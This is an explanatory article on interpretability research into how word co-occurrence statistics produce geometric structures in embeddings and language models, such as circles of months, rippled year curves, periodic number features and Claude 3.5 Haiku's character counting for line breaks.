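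### The co-occurrence matrix

Word-embedding models such as word2vec learn one vector for each word, and they learn it only from which words occur close together. Karkada and colleagues took the 25,000 commonest words in English Wikipedia and counted every pair up to 16 words apart, giving closer pairs more weight. Write P_ij for the share of all pairs that consist of words i and j, and P_i for the overall share of word i. If words were scattered at random, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalized co-occurrence matrix M* records how far each pair departs from this:

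M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

An entry ranges from −2 to 2 and is 0 when two words co-occur as often as chance predicts. A pair that occurs twice as often as chance gets 0.67. This is close to 0.69, the logarithm of the ratio, which linguists call pointwise mutual information.

Karkada and other colleagues had shown in 2025 that training word2vec is roughly equivalent to choosing vectors w whose dot products match this matrix, by minimising

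Σ_ij (w_i · w_j − M*_ij)²

Vectors with far fewer dimensions than there are words can't match every entry of the matrix. The best fit uses the matrix's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of values, one per word, that the matrix only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. Each dimension of the embedding holds one eigenvector multiplied by √λ, starting with the largest λ, and lowers the squared error by λ².

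### Four seasons by hand

Suppose that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same entry as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. The four seasons are few enough to work out its effect by hand. Give each season an entry of 1.2 with itself, 0.6 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season:

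| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Summer | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Winter | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Its eigenvectors are:

| Pattern (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Eigenvalue | Squared error it removes |
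|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 2.6 | 6.76 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 | 1.00 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.04 |

The first pattern has the same value for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them. The next two are the cosine and sine of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. After scaling, they place the seasons on a circle in calendar order, with spring at (0.71, 0), summer at (0, 0.71), autumn at (−0.71, 0) and winter at (0, −0.71). The last pattern raises spring and autumn by 0.22 and lowers summer and winter by the same amount, bending the circle into a shallow saddle.

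The last column shows exactly how much the circle reduces the error. The squared entries of the matrix add up to 8.80. A model with only the first pattern has an error of 2.04, and adding the circle cuts it to 0.04.

The circle comes first when neighbouring seasons co-occur more than opposite ones. Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee this. If opposite seasons had the entry 0.6 and neighbours 0.2, the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.4 and the circle only 0.6, so the model would mainly separate spring and autumn from summer and winter.

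The same reasoning works for twelve months, because the eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are sines and cosines. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence between months falls off roughly exponentially as the interval grows, and Karkada and colleagues show that a wave of frequency k then has an amplitude of about

a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where σ measures how gradually co-occurrence falls. Slower waves have larger amplitudes. The wave that completes one cycle a year gives the circle, and the one that completes two gives the saddle, which researchers call a "Pringle" after the crisp.

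The match with real embeddings is good but not exact. The simplest version of the proof assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but in Wikipedia about half are negative. Karkada and colleagues say this is why they usually mispredict the overall size of the waves, although they get the frequencies and relative sizes right. They also had to exclude "May" when finding the circle's plane, because the word is more often a verb.

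### Why years form a rippled curve

Years don't wrap round, so if the sequence starts at 1700, that year has neighbours on only one side and the matrix is no longer circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case separately, assuming that co-occurrence falls exponentially with the time between two years. The patterns are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest rises through most of the period, the next rises and then falls, and later ones oscillate faster with smaller amplitudes. Plotting the first two against each other gives an open arch, and adding the others makes it ripple.

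The years of the two world wars provide an informal check that the geometry follows the statistics of the text. Wikipedia has so many articles on those wars that their years don't follow the general pattern of co-occurrence, and the curve, which is predicted to be smooth, has kinks at those years.

A linear probe can read the year from this curve even though no coordinate need be the year itself, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. If x runs from −1 to 1, then

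x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The first sine accounts for 61% of the variance in x, and the first five for 89%. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced words on a loop, the squared error of a probe that uses r components falls at least roughly in proportion to 1/r. For places on a map, which have two coordinates, it falls more slowly, as 1/√r.

The researchers tested this on embeddings of the years from 1900 to 2020, fitting the probe to 60 of the years and testing it on 60 others. The error on the fitted years fell about as predicted. With 60 components, the probe could fit those years perfectly, but it did badly on the others unless the researchers penalised large weights.

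So the success of a linear probe for number doesn't show that a model has a separate number line. The nearly straight direction Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J might be a sum of such waves.

### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

If the circle came only from how often months appear with each other, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur. They actually edited the matrix, setting P_ij to P_i P_j for every pair of months, which made the whole 12 × 12 block zero. This edit is more selective than deleting sentences because it leaves the months' co-occurrences with all other words unchanged.

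In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months (again without May) still formed a circle in calendar order, and their dot products closely matched the erased co-occurrences.

The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" the reverse. In the researchers' model, the time of year t is a latent variable, meaning something that influences the text without necessarily appearing in it. The probability of word i at time t is

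P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i))

where t_i is the word's own season and g is a bump that peaks at zero and averages zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over t gives

P_ij = P_i P_j (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

where K measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. Translation symmetry therefore follows from the model and needn't be assumed. It also extends to every seasonal word, and the seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of such words. The edit changes only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries, which is too few to disturb the leading eigenvectors much.

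Karkada and colleagues tested this with a tiny matrix of the 12 months and 10 seasonal words, again with zeros between the months. The months came out in the correct order. When they used the words "one" to "seventeen" instead, the order was lost. Adding more seasonal words improved the reconstruction faster than adding random words did.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the better-known pattern in which subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". This pattern follows if words have several independent yes-or-no attributes that affect which words they occur with. Such analogies remain even when every sentence that contains both words of a pair is deleted.

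With the edited matrix, the simple model above has a target of zero for every pair of months, so arranging the months in a circle slightly increases the error on those 144 entries. The circle forms anyway because the same vectors have to match the months' co-occurrences with "ski", "beach" and thousands of other words. In this experiment, training selects the circle because it helps predict seasonal vocabulary, and the relations it creates between the months themselves are a by-product.

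### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) generalizes the result from shifts along a line or around a loop to other symmetries. A symmetry here is a set of rearrangements of the words that leave the co-occurrence matrix unchanged. The set is a group if doing one rearrangement after another always gives a rearrangement in the set, and each can be undone. For example, the 12 ways of moving all the months forward by the same number of places form a group. Storan and colleagues prove that if a family of words has a symmetry group, the coordinates of its embeddings come from the group's irreducible representations, the basic patterns that can't be split further without breaking the symmetry. For months, these patterns are sines and cosines.

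Their second case is the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western harmony. Moving every chord up by the same interval rearranges this set, as does inversion, which turns major chords into minor ones. Storan and colleagues extracted 24,374 chords from 371 Bach chorales and built a matrix by counting which ones occurred within three chords of each other. They then averaged all the entries that would be equal if the matrix were perfectly symmetric under these rearrangements. The averages explained 82.2% of the variance in the original matrix, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

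The resulting circle is the circle of fifths, on which C major's neighbours are F major and G major. Its order depends on which chords occur together, not on pitch. Similarly, numerals could form a prominent circle of period 10 if numbers ten apart co-occurred unusually often.

The last case is the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) examined open models with around 100 billion weights and found that most contain a decodable map of the stars. In all but one model, the map predicted the positions of objects left out of the fit, with a median error as low as 12° to 21°. If the co-occurrence of two stars depended only on the angle between them, the theory would predict spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. The three simplest place the stars on a sphere, and the others add ripples. Storan and colleagues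 found harmonics in roughly the predicted order in five of the seven models they reanalysed.

They scored each prediction by the cosine of the angle between a word's predicted and measured positions, after rotating the predicted shape to fit as well as possible. A perfect match scores 1. For the control, they shuffled the labels and fitted again:

| Words and source | Average cosine | Labels shuffled |
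|---|---|---|
| Months, in 17 million words of Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Chords, in Bach's chorales | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Chords, inside ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chords | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Stars, in four astronomy books | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Stars, inside Mistral Large 2, a language model | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The shuffled scores are above zero because even a wrong arrangement can be rotated into partial agreement.

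The high scores for months and chords mostly show how nearly symmetric the matrix is, because the predictions come from a symmetrised version of the same matrix that gives the measured embeddings. In a better test, which used separate chorales, symmetrised statistics from just 12 chorales predicted the embeddings for a held-out half of the collection with a cosine of 0.89, while the raw matrix needed about 50 chorales to do as well. The prediction for ChordBERT used the network's own activations, so it shows that they have the symmetry but not that they inherited it from the chord statistics.

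The evidence about stars is weaker still. Storan and colleagues began with 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence was significantly correlated with closeness in the sky. At their 5% threshold, about one of the 24 would pass by chance, so the correlation is probably real in some of the four. But because they chose the books for this correlation, they were likely to find some spherical structure. In general Wikipedia text, the correlation was only 0.01. Their explanation is that star guides describe neighbouring objects in sequence, whereas an encyclopedia uses many of the same names for other things.

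They estimate from simulations that 32 to 64 times as much text like these guides, or about 4 to 8 million words, could produce a sphere as clear as the one in Mistral Large 2. A large model could easily have been trained on that much. But it could also have learned the positions from tables of coordinates, and the comparison with the guides can't rule this out.

### From word embeddings to language models

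The proofs by Karkada, Storan and their colleagues cover only word embeddings, not language models with many layers. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones, so pairwise statistics could shape what the models learn later. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) supports this with an analysis of a simplified next-token predictor, in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics.

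Karkada and colleagues also looked for the predicted shapes in Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google with about two billion weights. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activation at the last token. The months formed a circle, the years from 1700 to 2020 formed a rippled curve, and the US states showed broad gradients across the map. The states showed similar patterns in EmbeddingGemma, a related model that turns whole sentences into vectors. These comparisons rely largely on plots looking alike, so they support the general shapes better than the exact amplitudes.

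Gemma's representations also differ from the theory's predictions. Gemma reads years one digit at a time, and it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 as more alike than the theory predicts, apparently because they share their last digits. The strongest pattern in its representations of US states separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, and the researchers left this pattern out of their comparison. The representation of "May" was off the circle of months when they gave the model the word alone, but it moved towards the circle over the layers when the prompt made clear that May was a month. Word embeddings can't adjust to context in this way, because they give each word a single vector.

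Neither group tested whether changing a large model's training text changes the model's geometry. Co-occurrence is therefore a plausible explanation for the geometry of large models, and it has predicted shapes well, but they haven't shown that it is the cause.

### Selected for what?

Feucht and colleagues describe geometric structures of this kind as an artifact of data statistics. In a word-embedding model, the circle still lowers the loss by an amount we can calculate, and training selects it because it helps predict which words occur together.

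The derivation uses only counts of word pairs and doesn't refer to arithmetic, so it would work equally well if nobody ever added months. Word embeddings are in effect a version of the experiment that removes a benefit, because the model can't add months. A benefit for addition therefore can't explain its circle, though the circle could still help with arithmetic in a model that has more layers. A plain-language summary published with the conference version, *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations*, says that the geometry "appears important for reasoning" about the order of events. For adding months in Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence is against this.

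Other circles do seem to exist for arithmetic. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, on lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The months formed a circle. "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", so giving related words similar vectors saved space. When the researchers widened the narrow layer, the months' vectors became perpendicular and the circle disappeared. The first ten Roman numerals were still in order at a width where the months' circle had disappeared.

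The circle is therefore useful to the autoencoder for a different reason than in word2vec. The autoencoder has to reproduce the words themselves, and it needs the circle only when it has too few dimensions to represent them separately. Word2vec has to reproduce the co-occurrences, which already contain the circle, so it needs the circle even when it has extra dimensions. Both reasons may apply to language models. Gemma 2 2B has about 256,000 tokens but only 2,304 dimensions, so it can't give each token its own dimension.

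Prieto and colleagues then trained a network on addition modulo a fixed number. Each pair of numbers appeared only once across the training and test data, so no pair co-occurred more than any other, but the network's representations of the numbers still formed circles. They attribute this to the network computing with sines and cosines. Keeping only the directions that carried these values lowered accuracy from 100% to 94.0%, while removing those directions lowered it to 3.1%. A network that learned which of two American cities lay further north or west developed a map for the same kind of reason. Keeping only the map's coordinates lowered its accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing them lowered it to 22.4%.

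A proposed test for telling the two kinds of structure apart checks whether a structure matches how often its elements occur together. The test works when no elements occur together more often than others, as in modular addition. It is less decisive for months, because a circular representation that matches how often months occur together in text may also be useful for calculation.

Numerals in real text raise the same difficulty, since nearby years and nearby Roman numerals co-occur. But if co-occurrence fell smoothly with distance, the waves with the longest periods would dominate, and circles of period 2, 5 and 10 wouldn't stand out. Something else has to produce those circles, such as periodic differences in how often number tokens appear.

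An experiment on months could separate the two benefits in a large model. Researchers would randomly swap month names in ordinary prose but leave them intact in questions about dates. If the circle still formed, calculation would be enough to produce it. Deleting sentences that mention two months wouldn't be a fair test, because the model could still learn the order of the months from words like "Christmas" and "ski".

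## When are periodic number features more than a trace of word frequency?

The periods of 2, 5 and 10 in number embeddings come partly from how often each number appears in text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same periods in a plain list of these counts. They then trained small language models under altered conditions to find out what a model adds.

### Peaks in models and in word counts

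A Fourier transform measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each frequency. For the embeddings e(0), e(1) and so on of the first N numbers, it is

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) e^(−2πiνn)

where ν is the number of cycles per step, so ν = 1/10 means a period of 10. A peak is a frequency at which F(ν) is unusually large. To measure the strength of period T, the researchers add up the squared size of F at 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T, and call the total Φ_T.

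Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3, Mamba, which is not a transformer, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. They didn't examine OLMo 2 32B, in which Kadlčík and colleagues had found little of the wave pattern, so the peaks may be less universal than Fu and colleagues claim.

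Word counts alone could produce such peaks. If each number ending in 0 appeared twice as often as any other number, the counts would repeat the pattern 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Apart from the average, their Fourier transform would consist of equal peaks at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. Real counts are less regular, but writers' preference for round numbers is probably one cause of their peaks.

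Learning these counts improves a model's predictions. In the models that Fu and colleagues trained, a token's embedding also helps to set its score as a possible next token. To give common numbers higher probabilities, the model must separate them from rare numbers along some direction, so the peaks in the counts will appear in the embeddings too.

### Why a peak doesn't make residues readable

Numbers with the same residue mod T form a class. A peak at period T shows that the average embeddings of the classes differ. To use a number's last digit (the case T = 10), a later layer must also be able to extract the class of each individual number. The classes are linearly separable if a linear probe can do this. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak can be arbitrarily large even when no linear probe does appreciably better than guessing.

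Their proof writes each number as n = r + mT, where r is its residue and m is the number of complete blocks of T below it. For T = 10, the number 17 has r = 7 and m = 1. They place each number on a line at

e(n) = Ar + Bm

Two residue classes and eight numbers are enough to show what happens. With T = 2, the classes are the even and odd numbers:

| Number n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
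| Residue r | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Block m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Position if A = 10, B = 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 13 |
| Position if A = 10, B = 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 200 | 210 | 300 | 310 |

For a period of 2, the transform subtracts the sum of the odd positions from the sum of the even ones. The result is −40 in both rows, so both have the same peak, Φ₂ = 40²/8 = 200. With B = 1, the even numbers lie between 0 and 3 and the odd ones between 10 and 13, so a linear probe, which can make only one cut, separates them. With B = 100, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and the best cut gets five of the eight numbers right. With 1,000 numbers it would get at most 501 right, barely better than chance.

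The peak depends only on the distance between the class averages, which is 10 in both rows. The variance between the averages is Φ₂/N = 25. The variance inside each class is 1.25 in the first row and 12,500 in the second, so the ratio of between-class to within-class variance falls from 20 to 0.002. With many dimensions, a probe can look for the direction with the highest ratio, but the problem remains if the ratio is low in every direction.

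The proof works only if both terms lie on the same line. The researchers' plain-language walkthrough puts them on independent axes, but a probe could then recover the residue from one axis alone.

The theorem also includes the claim that no linear probe can beat chance without a peak at period T, which is slightly too strong. If the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 are at positions 0, 0 and 3, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 are all at position 1, both classes average 1, so there is no peak. Yet a cut at 0.5 classifies five of the six numbers correctly. The claim does hold for a probe fitted by minimising the usual logarithmic loss. That loss is lowest here when the probe gives both classes equal probability, so the fitted probe would miss this cut.

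### Changing the training text

To find out what makes residues separable, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They used Llama 3's tokenizer, fitted linear probes to the number embeddings and scored them as

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, or 100 when written as a percentage. For residues modulo 10, a score of 85.4 means that the probe was right 86.9% of the time.

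They changed the training text, or how much of it the model could see at once, in several ways. To isolate numbers from one another, they left the text alone but divided it into segments with at most one number each and prevented the model from attending across the boundaries. To break the association between numbers and text, they replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of consecutive numbers from elsewhere. The new numbers followed one another naturally but no longer fitted the words around them. In the most destructive version, they replaced every number with an independent random draw, keeping only the overall frequencies. The scores for residues modulo 10 were:

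| Training condition | Score (κ, %) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| One number per segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other passages | 28.8 |
| Every number drawn independently | Chance |

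The peaks hardly changed in any of these conditions. Word frequency is therefore enough to produce the peaks, but not to make the residues separable. The probe's failure on independently drawn numbers also shows that it couldn't succeed just by memorising labels.

A model can learn separable residues from at least two sources of information. A model that sees one number at a time can learn only from the surrounding words, and it scores 45.0. A model trained on swapped numbers can learn from other numbers but not from the words, and it scores 28.8. English has some obvious clues to the last digit, such as the "st" after 1, 21 and 31 and the "nd" after 2, 22 and 32. Clues like these could explain why the model does fairly well even when it sees only one preceding token, although the researchers didn't trace the effect to particular phrases.

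On the original text, probes for other residues scored 96.1 modulo 2, 63.5 modulo 5 and 34.9 modulo 4, and close to chance modulo 3, 7 and 9. The modulo 5 score is oddly low, because a number's last digit determines its residue modulo 5. Merging the ten-way probe's answers for digits with the same residue, such as 2 and 7, would give a score of at least 83.6. A five-way linear probe can't easily recover this information, perhaps because numbers ending in 2 and 7 lie far apart, so a low score doesn't show that the embeddings lack the residue.

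### Changing the architecture and optimizer

The same text produced different results in different architectures. Fu and colleagues compared the transformer with Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two modern recurrent designs, and with an LSTM. They also compared two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes. Modulo 10, the scores were:

| Model | Muon | AdamW |
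|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM, 12 layers | Not reported | Near chance |

The LSTM had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Its peaks closely resembled those in the raw counts, so its embeddings probably contained little information about numbers beyond their frequency. Two classical methods trained on the same text, one of them word2vec, scored 29.3 and 27.1, well above the LSTM but far below the transformer.

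A version of the LSTM with 4 layers instead of 12 did no worse, so size was probably not the problem, even though the LSTM had only about half as many weights outside its embeddings as the other networks. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, raised the LSTM's score to 39 modulo 10 and 85 modulo 2. The text therefore contained enough information for separable residues, but the original LSTM had not put it into its embeddings.

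These results make earlier findings of agreement between models weaker evidence of usable structure. Štefánik and colleagues found the same 63 dominant frequencies in three families of language models, but similar training text could produce much of that agreement just through how often each number appears. They also used a probe to read exact numbers that they had left out of its training, which is better evidence because a peak alone can't produce that result.

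### Learning from sums

Networks can also acquire separable residues without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on addition problems alone and computed the loss only on the answers. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits and the tokenizer split them into groups of three digits.

Consider 123,456 + 700,800. The last groups add up to 1,256, so the network has to output 256 and carry 1. The next group is 123 + 700 + 1 = 824, and the answer is 824,256. In general, each output group is

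c = (a + b + γ) mod 1000

where γ is the carry, 0 or 1. Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 suit this task because those periods divide 1,000. On each of them, 1,256 and 256 share a point, so the network can drop the thousand without a separate step. These models used the same vectors for reading and writing tokens, so the need to get the output right acted directly on the embeddings. The probes were nearly perfect for residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 with both optimizers.

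In another version, the two numbers and their sum were all below 1,000, so each was a single token. No sum wrapped round, and these residues had no special role. The probes stayed near chance, and the peaks varied with the optimizer and the random seed. With AdamW, one network suddenly began to solve new sums after memorising the training examples, while the other never did.

Those two tasks differ in more than tokenization, since nine-digit sums are longer and far more numerous. A further experiment used six-digit sums throughout. The network learned the expected peaks and separable residues when each token held three digits, but learned neither when most six-digit numbers were single tokens. So whether training on addition produces this structure depends on the tokenizer.

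The base also matters. Networks trained on six-digit sums in base 10 developed separable residues modulo 2, 5 and 10, while those trained in base 15 developed them modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes stayed at chance. Using base 10 is not enough to produce separable residues, because the single-token sums also used it and produced none. The base does largely determine which periods appear, so a commenter in *What exactly is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, a Hacker News discussion of the study, was partly right to dismiss the periods as a result of using base 10.

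Fu and colleagues explain the effect of the base with the Chinese remainder theorem. A residue modulo 10 is equivalent to a pair of residues, one modulo 2 and one modulo 5. For example, 7 is the only digit that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 and a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A network can therefore add modulo 2 and modulo 5 separately. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but base 16 can't be split like this because its only prime factor is 2.

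This can't be the whole explanation. The small networks that Nanda and colleagues studied learned circles for addition modulo 113, which is prime and doesn't split into independent parts. And although 16 doesn't split either, the parity of a sum still depends only on the parity of the numbers added, so it is unclear why training in base 16 didn't produce at least a parity feature.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) gives some independent support for the split into 2 and 5. It compares a transformer trained on multiplication in the ordinary way with one trained by implicit chain of thought, which starts with written-out working and gradually removes it. In the second model's last layer, the ten digits formed a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. A digit's position around its pentagon gives its residue modulo 5, and the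 pentagon it is on gives its residue modulo 2. The ordinary model's last layer had no obvious pattern.

### What did training on text select?

Drawing every number independently removes a benefit, as leaving copied tokens out of the loss does. The context can no longer help a model predict a number, and the number can no longer help it predict the surrounding words, so the model gains nothing by telling numbers apart beyond learning how common each one is. Separable residues don't form under these conditions, which is good evidence that in ordinary training they form because information about particular numbers lowers the loss on text.

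This result is much weaker evidence that training selected for residues themselves. When numbers are drawn independently, no information about a number helps prediction, including its size and whether it is likely to be a year or a price. Training may favour embeddings that fit each number's contexts, and separable residues may be a by-product. A more selective experiment would replace each number with a random one that has the same last digit, so that only the last digit would still help prediction. If residues still became separable, their relation to the text would be enough to explain why.

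Arithmetic can't explain all of the structure that models learn from text. A model trained on segments that each contain only one number can't learn from sums, yet it still scores 45.0. Networks trained only on addition have no prose to learn from, so their structure must come from sums. Ordinary text contains both prose and sums, so finding separable residues in a large language model doesn't show which one produced them.

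Fu and colleagues didn't measure whether removing separable residues from a trained model raises its loss on text, so we can't tell from their study whether the finished models use this structure for prediction or whether continued training maintains it. In their closest test, they took the model trained on the original text and the one trained on independently drawn numbers, and trained both further on sums of six and nine digits. The first model learned faster, but the two models also differed in what else they had learned about numbers, so the advantage may not come from residues.

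Other arithmetic experiments also suggest that periodic features are useful. In *FoNE*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026) built number embeddings directly from sines and cosines. On six-digit addition, a model using them reached 99% accuracy with 64 times less training data than models using ordinary tokens. When language models were about to give a wrong answer, Štefánik and colleagues shifted their activations towards the wave pattern for the right one. In the best layers, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Since the inserted pattern encoded the right answer, the experiment shows that later layers can use such patterns, but not that an imprecise wave caused the original error.

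Researchers could easily run the missing test on text by removing the directions that separate last digits and measuring the loss on tokens in and around numbers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a similar test for information about a token's position. Removing 20 directions that carried this information from the heads that wrote it raised next-token loss by 0.0117 nats, compared with 0.0011 for 20 random directions. The rise was largest, at 0.028 nats, for tokens inside numbers. For last digits, researchers would need to compare the result with the effect of removing other directions that carry equally strong information about numbers, because random directions would be too easy a comparison.

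### Convergent evolution in networks

In biology, convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages facing similar conditions independently evolve similar traits. Vertebrates and cephalopods such as the octopus, for example, evolved eyes separately. Fu and colleagues apply the term to networks with different designs that develop similar representations of numbers. They distinguish spectral convergence, in which the networks share spectral peaks, from geometric convergence, in which residues are separable in each network.

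The analogy with convergent evolution is poor for the periodic peaks. When separate lineages evolve the same trait, biologists often take this as a sign that selection favoured it, since the lineages are unlikely to have all arrived at it by chance. But the counts of numbers in text already have the peaks, and nothing trained or selected those counts. Networks that learn from similar text therefore don't acquire the peaks independently.

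Separable residues are a better case of features that are more than a trace of word frequency. Transformers and two recurrent designs acquired them from the same text, but the LSTM didn't, so the text alone doesn't guarantee them. Transformers trained only on sums also acquired them. The comparison between text and sums comes closest to the biological one, because the two kinds of training reward different things. It also shows why we can't infer from convergence what a structure was selected for, since the same residues became separable both when training on text without any arithmetic and when training on sums without any prose.

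How much two networks have converged also depends on the measure. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, a blog essay prompted by discussion of the study, describes a similar problem in comparisons between image and language models. Researchers had measured how often the two kinds of model agree on which items in a collection are most alike. Agreement was about 0.135 with 1,024 items but 0.001 with some 15 million under a strict criterion. With few items to choose from, models can agree on the nearest one because nothing else is close. A shared peak is similarly easy to find and is little evidence of how each network arranges individual numbers.

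Even separable residues may arise for reasons that the experiments on small models missed. For residues modulo 10, the probe scored 99.9 on GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights, and 100 on Llama 3 8B. For residues modulo 7, it did no better than chance on either model but scored 84.4 on DeepSeek-V3. Seven doesn't divide 10 or 1,000, so neither decimal rounding nor carrying in groups of three digits obviously explains why those residues would be separable.

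## What happens when predicting text requires counting?

It is unclear how much keeping track of a number's last digit helps a language model predict ordinary text. The benefit of counting characters is clearer in fixed-width text, such as many emails, court rulings and source-code files. Software that wraps this text starts a new line whenever the next word won't fit, so a model needs the current line's length to predict a newline, the character that ends a line. But the model receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths or the position of the margin.

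In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts these line breaks. They removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually broke lines in the right places at every width.

### A worked line

In one prompt from Gurnee and colleagues, the line width is 50 characters and the third line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 including its space, so the model should predict a newline. They compare this with a prompt about element 50, where "tin" needs only 4 characters and fits.

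The model also has to infer the line width. The first two lines have 49 and 47 characters, and adding the next word to each would have made them 53 and 55. Any width from 49 to 52 is consistent with these lines, and "aluminum" would fit at the top of that range. The model gave the newline a probability of 0.79.

A rough calculation shows how much counting characters can reduce a model's loss. Suppose that a newline follows every nine tokens on average. A model that used only this frequency would always give the newline a probability of 0.1. Its loss would be 2.30 nats at each newline and 0.11 at each of the other nine tokens, or about 3.25 nats per line. A model that gave the newline a probability of 0.79 at the right place and almost nothing elsewhere would have a loss of about 0.24 nats per line. Counting tokens instead of characters would achieve only part of this reduction, because tokens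 vary in length.

### From token lengths to a line break

Haiku's embeddings encode each token's length. Attention heads in the first layer combine these lengths into an estimate of the character count. Each head attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by an average length of 4, plus a correction for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. If the tokenizer split the line above into eight tokens of 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7 characters, the average would give 8 × 4 = 32 and the corrections would add 10, making 42.

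No single head covers a whole line, but five heads in the first layer together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97. A partly different set of heads counts the characters between one newline and the next and stores this width at the newline. Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines into one.

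Other heads compare the count with the width. An attention head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of one vector from the current token and one from the earlier token. The heads that detect the margin in effect rotate the count before making this comparison. A single circle with a period of 200 shows why that works. A width of 50 lies at 90° on the circle and a count of 42 at 75.6°, so rotating the count by 14.4° makes them coincide. In general the score is

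cos(360° × (k − i − ε)/200)

where k is the width, i is the count and ε is the number of remaining characters at which the score peaks, here 8. The same rotation matches a count of 72 with a width of 80, so one head can work for every width. If the model represented count and width as positions on a straight line, the dot product would just multiply them. The result would keep rising as the line grew, with no peak near the margin.

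A cosine is nearly flat around its peak, so with 5 characters remaining instead of 8, the score above is still 0.996. Haiku uses several such heads, usually about three in a layer, and each responds most at a different distance from the margin. One head alone couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but their combined output can.

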